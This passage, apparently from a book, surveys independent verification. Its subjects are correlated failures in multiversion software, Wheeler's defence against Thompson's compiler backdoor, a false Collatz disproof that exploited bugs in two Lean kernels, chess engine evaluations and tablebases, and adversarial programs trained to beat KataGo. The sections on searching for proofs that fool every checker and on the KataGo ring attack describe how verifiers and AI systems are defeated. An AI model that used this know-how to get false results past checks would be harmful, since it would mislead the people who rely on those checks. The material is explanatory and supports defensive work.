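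2. In use, the inputs vary. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[t], and both fail with probability E[t²].
3. The variance of t is defined as Var(t) = E[t²] − E[t]². Rearranging this gives P(both fail) = E[t]² + Var(t).

The first term, E[t]², is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. In almost any real task, some inputs are harder than others, so two programs will fail together more often than the product predicts.

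For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, a randomly chosen program fails on each hard input with probability 0.1, and every program handles the other inputs correctly. One program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and two both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.001² = 0.000001, which is a hundred times too low. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

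The second program still makes failure ten times rarer in this example. A second program helps much less when most programs fail on the hard inputs. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, nearly all failures come from inputs on which 60 or 70 per cent of programs fail. A single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37 per cent.

Adding programs can make failure more likely when the majority decides. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a single program chosen at random fails with probability 0.6. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula for voting, a majority of three fails with probability 0.648, and the probability is higher still for larger groups.

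Engineers cannot use the formula to calculate a new system's reliability, because measuring t(x) would require many separately written programs. The formula also describes the average pair, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. The formula is a reason not to multiply failure rates, but engineers still have to test the pair they have built.

### Deliberately different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They asked what happens if the teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

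P(both fail) = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two programs built by different methods could therefore fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose each method has its own 1 per cent of hard inputs, on which its programs fail with probability 0.1. The result depends on how many of the hard inputs the methods share:

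| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 |
| Half | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 100, as chance would give | 0.000001 |
| None | 0 |

If two methods are equally reliable on average, Littlewood and colleagues expect a pair built by different methods to do better than a pair built by one method, even when many inputs are hard for both. They found no real application in which engineers could justify assuming a negative covariance. The one experiment they cite that found a negative covariance used deliberately planted errors, and they call it rather contrived.

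Using different methods can also have drawbacks. If the second method is much less reliable than the first, a mixed pair can be worse than two programs built by the better method. Airbus used diverse software in the A320's flight controls, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on this. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the contact between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing's concern was reasonable, since several versions built to the same wrong requirement will all be wrong. Both companies used different processors in their backup computers.

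### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same written requirements to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to determine from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each was given a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs.

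Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results per input, and they counted any difference as a failure.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the rates Knight and Leveson measured would have produced only about 126 such inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

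Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, when chance alone would have produced about two shared failures.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics and did not think the requirements were ambiguous.

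The programs were nevertheless more reliable in groups. A single program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 0.004 per cent, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' figure would have been roughly 0.0001 per cent. These are averages, and some single programs were more reliable than some groups of three.

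### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, objected strongly to the experiment, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| The students programmed casually and wrote poor versions | The versions failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments |
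| 200 tests are too few for critical software | The students had already tested their programs, and the 200 tests only decided which ones entered the experiment |
| A six-page specification left little room for different designs | It was short because it left the design to the students, while UCLA's 64 pages prescribed algorithms |
| UCLA's later experiment found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance | Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and UCLA published no test of independence |

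The first answer is weaker than it looks, because Knight and Leveson concede that one of the UCLA experiments may have used especially difficult inputs, which would make the comparison unfair. Their best evidence is a replication by a group led by Eckhardt, which included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from a NASA project at four universities, where the programmers had used a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

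These experiments don't settle how professionals would do on large systems, because they all used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson mention only one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program shared failures with that of an inexperienced student. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment with industrial programmers in which a second version covered for about 70 per cent of the first version's failures. The second version was clearly useful, but a reliable version that failed independently would have covered for nearly all of them, unless the mechanism for switching between versions was at fault.

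Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than the reaction to it suggested. They claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that nobody should assume it when calculating the reliability of a critical system.

### Repeating the search for a plane of order 10

A second program's agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. The 1989 and 2011 searches for a projective plane of order 10 agreed only that there were none, and a program that wrongly skipped half the cases would also give that answer.

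Intermediate totals are a much better basis for comparison, because a program that skips some partly filled grids or counts some twice is unlikely to get exactly the right number. The three different totals that Bright and colleagues found were therefore more informative than the matching answers. If the programs were meant to count the same thing, at least two of the totals were wrong.

A SAT certificate lets a reader check the search result without relying on two search programs to make different mistakes. Independent work is still useful for checking the translation of the geometry into clauses, since a second team could write its own translation and compare the two.

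### Checking one compiler with another

A second program can also expose sabotage. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler with a hidden routine in its machine code. When the compiler translated the login program, the routine added a backdoor, and when it translated its own source code, the routine copied itself into the new compiler. The source code of both programs was clean, so nobody would find the routine by reading it, and recompiling the compiler only passed the routine on.

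David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a check for this attack in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from another supplier. The tester first confirms that the suspect compiler produces an exact copy of itself from its own source code, and then takes three steps:

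1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect's source code. Call the resulting compiler X.
2. Use X to translate the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

Suppose a second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code to produce X, and X compiles the same source code to produce Y. X will differ from the suspect compiler because the second compiler chooses different machine instructions. But if the suspect has not been tampered with, both are translations of the same source code, so they should produce the same output from the same input. The suspect produces a copy of itself when it compiles its source code, so Y should be identical to the suspect. If the suspect contains Thompson's routine and the second compiler does not, neither X nor Y will contain it, and Y will not match the suspect.

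The second compiler can be slow or have bugs, as long as it translates this one source code correctly. Wheeler used Intel's compiler to check GCC and showed that the method detects a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output, but a match is strong evidence that the compiler corresponds to its source code, because two large files are very unlikely to agree in every bit by accident. The tester still has to read the source code, because sabotage written openly into it would appear in both files.

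A saboteur would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to defeat the check. This is hard if the tester can choose the second compiler from many, including some the saboteur has never seen.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Lean project also relies on several checkers. In June 2026, it presented slides (Lean, 2026) that listed kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, and argued that disagreement between independent kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". The next month, two of those kernels accepted the same false proof.

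The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof he had produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker Chris Bailey had written in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it. According to extracts from de Moura's postmortem that skybrian posted, the Lean team had a fix ready within an hour.

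The bug was in how the official Lean kernel handled nested inductive types, for which it builds an auxiliary type. Some types have phantom parameters, which appear in none of their stored data. These parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. A user could supply a meaningless expression and use it to prove False. Doing so required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel, because Lean checks the expressions in ordinary code before the kernel receives them.

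Nanoda did check expressions in that position, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked projections. A projection is an expression that takes one part out of a structure, such as the second coordinate of a point. It includes the name of the structure's type, which nanoda did not check. In Kumar's proof, the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected.

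A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the official code. Lean's Kernel Arena page on lean4lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation". It now rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena but also rejects seven valid ones, including a test called "navier-stokes-euler", so when two checkers disagree, somebody still has to find out which one is wrong.

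Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that people found both bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available. If he is right, people may keep finding bugs in separately written checkers at about the same time, because they are searching all the checkers with similar tools.

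De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, but anyone who had skipped one week's update to it would have had no warning from either kernel. According to Lean's release notes, the bug in the official kernel could be exploited even against people who used comparator.

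Paulson announced the refutation as "sensational news" on his blog, Machine Logic, before explaining that it was wrong. The title of his post, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, suggests a different defence, which is to keep complicated code out of the kernel. Isabelle constructs types like these outside its kernel, from simpler definitions that the kernel checks, so a mistake in the construction code cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles these types itself, so any separate checker for Lean has to reimplement that complicated part.

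### Searching for a mistake that every checker accepts

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random. This is reasonable for emergencies in a reactor, but someone trying to get a false proof accepted can choose the input. In the worked example, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If there are a billion possible inputs, 100,000 of them defeat both programs, and this person needs to find only one. The probability of failure is then the probability that they find one, however rare such inputs are.

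A searcher cannot fool both the official kernel and nanoda by putting a separate trick for each into the same proof, because each checker would reject the step meant for the other. Kumar's proof worked because the official kernel skipped an expression, so he could fill the gap with whatever nanoda would accept. Two bugs that each required a different expression in the same place would have been much harder to combine. Missing checks are therefore especially dangerous when several checkers have to agree.

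Separately written checkers still make it harder to find a false proof that they will all accept. According to the Lean 4.33.0 release notes, an external checker such as nanoda can stop the bugs that get past comparator. But nobody can calculate a combined failure rate by multiplying the checkers' individual rates, and each public bug report gives an attacker half of what they need to fool people who have not updated.

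The people who maintain the checkers can use the same kind of search. Version 4.34.0, in September, fixed three soundness issues found by adversarial testing with AI, according to Lean (2026). A checker with a formal proof of its own correctness is a stronger defence, because there are no bugs for a search to find as long as the proof covers the program as it actually runs. The Lean community ran one such checker, con-leche, on the Riemann proof.

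Another defence, suggested by Wheeler's method, is to use a checker that the searcher could not test against, such as a private one or one written after the proof is published. Lean's exported proofs are plain data, so people can recheck them years later with newer programs. The July versions of the two kernels would still accept Kumar's disproof, but the corrected versions reject it.

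## What a chess engine's evaluation means and when it is wrong

A chess engine's evaluation is a single number, positive if White is better and negative if Black is. It comes with nothing to recheck, whereas anyone can run a newer checker on an old Lean proof. People trust these numbers mainly because engines that use them win games. For positions with few pieces, people can also compare the numbers with tables of exact results.

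### From search to a number

An engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it gives a value to each position where it stops. It then works backwards, taking the highest value available on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. Programmers call this minimax.

In this invented example, the players have equal material and White is considering three moves:

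| White's move | Value after one reply | Value after another reply | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Pawn takes queen: −6.0 | King moves: +3.0 | −6.0 |
| Castles | Black castles: +0.4 | Black advances a pawn: +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Advances a pawn | Knight takes the pawn: −1.0 | Not examined | −1.0 or lower |

The engine chooses castling and displays +0.4. It can safely skip Black's last reply to the pawn move, because another reply already limits White to −1.0, which is worse for White than castling.

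Engines also skip moves that merely look bad, which is riskier. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 of its engine, searching 50 half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn), examined an average of about 1.5 moves at each step, or roughly 640 million positions in total. The Stockfish team gives a top speed of more than 500 million positions a second for version 18, so a search of this size would take the fastest computers little more than a second. With 30 moves at each step, about the same number of positions would cover only six half-moves. Because it skips moves, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a search that didn't skip them would find sooner.

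Programmers used to write the rules for valuing the final positions by hand. The rules added up the values of the pieces and adjusted the total, for example by subtracting a fraction of a pawn for a knight at the edge of the board. The grandmaster Luke McShane explained in *Tech mate* (2020) that more sophisticated rules took longer to calculate, so the engine could examine fewer positions. The Stockfish team added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the last hand-written rules in version 16.1.

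### What +1.00 means

Chess engines traditionally gave evaluations in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. In December 2022 the Stockfish team changed its scale so that +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The developers fit the scale to games that Stockfish plays against itself, with about a minute per player.

Developers refit the conversion from the engine's internal scores to displayed evaluations as the engine changes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a refit in September 2026, based on about 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games. A position that had shown 0.78 would now show about 1.00, although the engine's moves and internal calculations had not changed. Anyone comparing old and new analysis could mistake this for a change in how the engine assesses the position.

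The fitted curve gives the chance of winning at evaluation x as

W(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.199)).

The chance of losing is W(−x), and the rest is the chance of a draw. These figures are for positions in which about a quarter of the original material has gone:

| Evaluation | White wins | Draw | Black wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | less than 0.01% |
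| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | less than 0.01% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

An evaluation of +0.50 is much closer to a draw than to a win, and the difference between +0.50 and +1.50 is very large. But this applies to games between two very strong engines. Human players make more mistakes, so the website Lichess uses a flatter curve to convert evaluations into winning chances. Its formula, quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using*, gives White 59 per cent at +1.00, while Stockfish's curve gives 75 per cent if a draw counts as half a win.

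Other engines use their own scales. *Understanding Chess Engines' Evaluations*, a guide for players, warns that +1 from Komodo, a commercial engine, almost never means the same as +1 from Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, originally predicted only an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, so 50 per cent could mean a certain draw or a wild position that either side might win. Its networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019, according to the project's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020).

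Engines can also disagree about the position itself. In a 2020 championship game described in Sadler's *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Leela had given up two pieces for an attack. Stockfish showed −1.55, which favoured Black, while Leela showed −0.11. A few moves later Stockfish's evaluation came to agree with Leela's, and the game was drawn. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence today that an evaluation is correct, because the Stockfish team trains its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network has scored. If Leela misjudges a type of position, Stockfish may learn the same mistake.

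### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase gives the correct result for every position with a particular set of pieces. A program builds it as follows:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
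4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, and a pawn promotion leads to one with different pieces, so in both cases the program looks up the result in another table it has already built. Every other result follows from the rules of chess and the results of the positions one move later, so there is no evaluation that could be wrong.

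Free tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof) reports that there are 423,836,835,667,331 positions with exactly seven pieces and that the tables take up 18.4 terabytes. Eight pieces allow almost a hundred times as many positions. In a reply to Nordlandia's *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Ronald de Man, who wrote the program that generates these tables, estimated that the largest eight-piece tables without pawns would need 37.2 terabytes of working memory at one byte per position.

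Lichess has already put part of the eight-piece set online. Lichess' *Op1* explains that this part covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. Neither can promote until a capture occurs, and any capture leads to a seven-piece table. The program can therefore solve these positions without most of the other eight-piece tables. These positions make up only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. Lichess describes the complete set as "not on the horizon".

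### Errors in the tables

The method is exact, but a program can carry it out wrongly. *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, by Hurd and Haworth, gives examples. The table generator FEG failed to record positions that were already checkmate in endings where the longest win was a single move, such as two knights against a lone king. Larger tables looked up results in the faulty ones, so the error spread to seven four-piece tables and 35 five-piece tables. An early table by Ken Thompson was correct only if pawns always promoted to queens, a condition Thompson had stated.

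A program can also misread a correct table. Some tables count the moves to checkmate, while others count the moves to the next capture or pawn move. Hurd and Haworth show that an engine that confuses the two can fail to take an undefended piece.

One way to check a table is to compare each entry with the entries one move later. Checking only wins, draws and losses this way is not enough, because false wins could point to one another in a circle. If the table also stores the distance to the end, that distance has to shrink along a winning line, which rules out circles. The checker should also be separate from the generator. Eugene Nalimov, who produced a widely used set of tables, checked each one, but Hurd and Haworth note that his checking program shared 80 per cent of its code with the generator. Better evidence is that his tables and those of another author, Wirth, contained identical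 numbers of a rare type of position for all endings with up to five pieces.

De Man's free Syzygy tables come with two kinds of check. *syzygy1/tb* describes programs that look for inconsistencies caused by hardware or compression errors, though they cannot handle endings in which both sides have the same pieces, including pawns. A quicker program recalculates each file's checksum to detect damage from copying or storage, but a match shows only that the user has the same file as everyone else.

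For four-piece endings without pawns, Hurd also wrote the rules of chess as about 60 definitions in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved that every table entry followed from them. Readers still have to compare the definitions with the official rules. The tables also leave out castling. Lichess estimates that positions with castling rights make up less than 0.2 per cent of all eight-piece positions.

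When Stockfish finds a forced route into a position that a tablebase lists as won, it displays a number just below 200, such as 199.50 if the route takes 50 half-moves. If the display changes from +3.00 to +199.50, Stockfish has gone from estimating the advantage to finding a forced win, which a user might mistake for a growing advantage.

### How engines earn their record

Outside the tablebases, the main evidence for an engine's evaluations is its results in games. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, which corresponds to a score of up to about 56 per cent against the older version.

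Even a clear winner can have only a small rating lead, because top engines draw so often. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The difference is about 60 points by the formula. Measuring small differences accurately usually takes tens of thousands of games.

Volunteers lend the project their computers for such tests through a system called Fishtest. The Stockfish team reports that these computers played roughly a billion games in the year before version 15. The developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for that version and kept the best 200.

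The forum thread *Stockfish 15.1 is ready* contains the result of one such test. Fishtest compared how probable the results were if the change was worth 2.5 points, on its own version of the Elo scale, with how probable they were if it was worth 0.5. As the games came in, it calculated the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. The change would pass if the logarithm reached 2.94, which corresponds to a ratio of about 19, and fail if it reached −2.94. The logarithm reached 2.95 after 216,696 games, of which the new version had won 57,891 and lost 57,240, a gain of about one ordinary Elo point.

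Under these limits, a change worth only 0.5 points has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. With thousands of tests, some nearly useless changes will pass by luck, so the developers also track each version's strength against older ones. Next Chess Move runs separate tests. In 500 games, it measured one September version as 131 points stronger than Stockfish 15, with a margin of error of 13 points.

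However, tests between two versions of Stockfish can miss a mistake when both misjudge the same position, because it may not affect the result. Games against rival engines are a better test, and the best-known competition is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish won its nineteenth title in 2026 by beating Reckless, a newcomer to the final, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Volunteers also publish separate rating lists for slower games and blitz, which Banks (2026) links to in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

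All these results measure average play. An engine with a rating far above any human's can still be wrong about a particular position.

### Fortresses and other errors

A fortress is a position where the weaker side cannot win but can stop the opponent from making progress. Engines misjudge fortresses because they count the opponent's large material advantage and find no immediate reason to discount it. A person may notice that the stronger side cannot break through, but an engine can search 40 moves of shuffling without detecting the draw.

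*Understanding Chess Engines' Evaluations* gives examples of wrong evaluations by Stockfish 14, released in 2021. In a game between Valery Salov and Viktor Korchnoi, the engine showed −5.45, apparently an easy win for Korchnoi, but to hold the position Salov only had to keep his rook on one row and avoid a queen sacrifice that would lead to a lost pawn ending. The engine also showed −11.50 in a completely blocked position where neither side could make progress, and +0.75 in an ending that the tablebases list as a draw. Newer versions may judge some of these positions correctly, and the guide calls such errors rare.

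According to the guide, a position may be a fortress if its evaluation stays the same as the search deepens. This sign is useful but unreliable. In a 164-move game in the 2020 championship, Stockfish's evaluation had been stuck at 1.14 for many moves before it offered Leela a pawn. Taking the pawn left Leela's back row undefended, and Stockfish won.

Very long wins are hard for the opposite reason, because the position looks as though nothing is happening. In the longest seven-piece ending, the winning side needs 517 moves to force a decisive capture. A search of 50 half-moves covers only 25 of them. Such a win is usually impossible in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Shorter wins can also be difficult. Tigran Petrosian and Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 in which Petrosian had a winning position, according to Lichess's new tables.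 The win is tricky to find even with an engine's help.

A strong human can sometimes see an error of this kind during a game. In *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes a 2019 game in which Stockfish played Black against AllieStein, a neural-network engine. After 19 moves the pawns had blocked the centre and Stockfish showed 0.00. Sadler thought White had "an extremely serious advantage". White's knight could reach a strong central square that no black pawn could guard, and White could open the queenside whenever convenient. Black had no similar plan, and AllieStein won.

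The result supports Sadler's judgement but doesn't prove it, because Stockfish may have made its decisive mistake later. Stockfish also won the match by 14 games to 5, with 81 draws, so a spectator who always preferred AllieStein's evaluation would usually have done worse. Sadler had a specific reason to distrust Stockfish's evaluation, based on a pawn structure he knew well. That version of Stockfish still relied on hand-written rules, which can easily undervalue a slow plan in a blocked position.

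### Programs trained to beat KataGo

The opponents in these tests were trying to play good chess. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues instead tested KataGo, a superhuman Go program, against programs trained only to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). These programs played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which strategies won.

The first successful program led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer rules used for scoring still favoured the attacker. Critics considered this a technicality, since human players would have scored those games as wins for KataGo. A later attack was harder to dismiss. Go players capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to detect the threat until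 it was too late to save the ring, and it lost the game because it lost so many stones.

This attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program was weak at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Other Go programs were vulnerable too, so the weakness was not limited to one training run. Giving KataGo more time to search helped but did not solve the problem.

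Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For each, they trained new attackers against the defended program:

| Defence | Success rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, for nine rounds | 81% |
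| Researchers trained a new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against known attacks, but none in that study stopped an opponent trained specifically to defeat it. These new attackers found other ways to win, most of them variations on the ring.

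## How chess players, commentators and theorists came to defer to engines

Almost everyone in chess now accepts an engine's evaluation over a human's, although engines still misevaluate fortresses and some slow plans. The change took about thirty years and began in endgames with very few pieces, where tablebases gave exact results.

### Endgames and openings

For more than a century, theorists thought that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by sheltering in a corner. In 1981 the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman listed the key position as unresolved but "probably a draw". NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to Stockfish's code, explains that White wins it in 45 moves. White has to force Black out of the corner and then stop Black from building the same shelter in another corner.

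ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* credits the discovery that two bishops usually beat a knight to Ken Thompson's endgame databases, which he computed in the 1980s and published in 1991. Some of these wins take up to 66 moves, more than the 50-move rule allows. FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed extra moves in certain endings for a few years, then went back to 50 for all of them in 1992. Theorists had good reason to accept Thompson's results, because a doubter could choose any defence for the knight and look up a winning reply in the database.

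No table covers the opening, so theorists who defer to engines there rely on evaluations. Players once judged openings by experience and taste, but according to TechSpot, anyone can now put the same opening into the same software and get the same number. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, argues that rival schools of chess thought have become irrelevant as a result. AlphaZero and Leela also often advanced the pawns at the edge of the board early, and grandmasters soon copied them, although theorists had traditionally considered these moves slow.

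Most professionals take advice from the same leading engines and will repeat any mistake those engines make about an opening, a risk known as common-cause failure.

### When a person could still correct the machine

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov suspected that a human player had secretly helped the computer. He never proved it, but Anicker points out that the accusation was plausible, because a human could still have improved the computer's play. Deep Blue calculated far better than any person but was weaker at long-term planning.

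Kasparov then promoted "advanced chess", in which each player could consult an engine during the game. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in running several engines and comparing their analysis. For a time, a person with an engine could do better than a stronger player or an engine alone.

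Unaided players were becoming less able to beat engines. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to the program Deep Fritz by 4 to 2 and overlooked a checkmate in one move. Since then, top players have had little reason to play serious matches against engines on equal terms.

Human help remained valuable for longer, but it probably no longer is. During commentary on the 2024 world championship, a former title challenger said that about ten years earlier he would have taken on a supercomputer with his own knowledge and an ordinary laptop, but that he was now unsure he could add anything even to a supercomputer. The German grandmaster Vincent Keymer goes further, saying that human players can no longer correct engines.

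Anicker gives Stockfish's rating in April 2025 as 3642, against a human record of 2882. Taken literally, the gap means the human would score about 1 per cent of the points. The two ratings come from separate groups of players, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Preparing with an engine

The rules ban engines during ordinary tournament games, so players use them beforehand and try to memorise the results. According to TechSpot, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory. In the 2018 world championship between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, all 12 slow games were draws. The Spectator reports that fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches had a winner, compared with 75 per cent in an 1886 match. It attributes the difference to modern players making fewer mistakes.

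A player who relies on memorised moves can be helpless when the opponent plays something else. A commentator at the 2024 championship described a "terrible" disconnect between computer preparation and a player's own understanding. The grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical use of engines "hitting spacebar", after the keyboard shortcut that plays the engine's first choice.

### Correspondence chess

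Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. This makes their games the best available test of what a person can add to an engine's analysis. The table shows results from six world championship finals, based on figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| Final | White wins | Draws | Black wins | Share drawn |
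|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 22 | 90 | 8 | 75.0% |
| 27th | 13 | 120 | 3 | 88.2% |
| 29th | 8 | 123 | 5 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 6 | 127 | 3 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 12 | 121 | 3 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 7 | 119 | 10 | 87.5% |

The figure for the 32nd final understates how rare wins were. The last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games, so at least 116 of the other 120 games, or about 97 per cent, were draws. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, which suggests that something other than bad moves decided them. In the thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a spectator noted that there had been nine wins in the next final and assumed that a player had withdrawn. Another contributor replied that the grandmaster Aleksandr Dronov had died.

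Jon Edwards, the winner of the 32nd championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that a person could still make a difference until recently. In one game, the engines of the time and a 2014 opening book preferred a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could then set up a blockade and draw, so he played a new rook move instead and won. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with another new move, which he found himself and confirmed with an engine. He considers such wins much harder now that engines use neural networks, and says that one of his wins in the final came from a clerical error.

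In his view, the human's remaining role is to manoeuvre for a very long time while the pawns stay fixed, hoping to exploit a small advantage that the engine can't convert within its search. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the final and needed 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so he changed his plan, and the game ended in a draw.

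The ICCF has also written machine verdicts into its rules. According to its *World Championship 29 Final*, players could claim a result based on the six-piece tablebase. A reader commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* explains that organisers have tried splitting the points in some draws 3–1 instead of 2–2, depending on who has more material at the end, to get more varied results.

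### The evaluation bar

The commentators at the 2013 world championship were distinguished players who worked without engines to give a human view, but viewers with an engine at home could immediately see when they were wrong. In 2014 the organisers compromised by displaying a bar beside the board, part white and part black, that moves towards whichever side the engine rates as better. It doesn't show the engine's recommended move, so the commentators still have to work out why the evaluation has changed.

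Anicker studied about 271 hours of commentary on world championships and their qualifying tournaments from 2013 to 2024. He found that commentators usually start from the engine's evaluation bar and quickly withdraw or soften an opinion that conflicts with it. They used phrases such as "the engine says" 158 times. When they wanted to praise a move that the engine rated poorly, they often called it good "practically speaking", which concedes that the engine's evaluation is the objective one.

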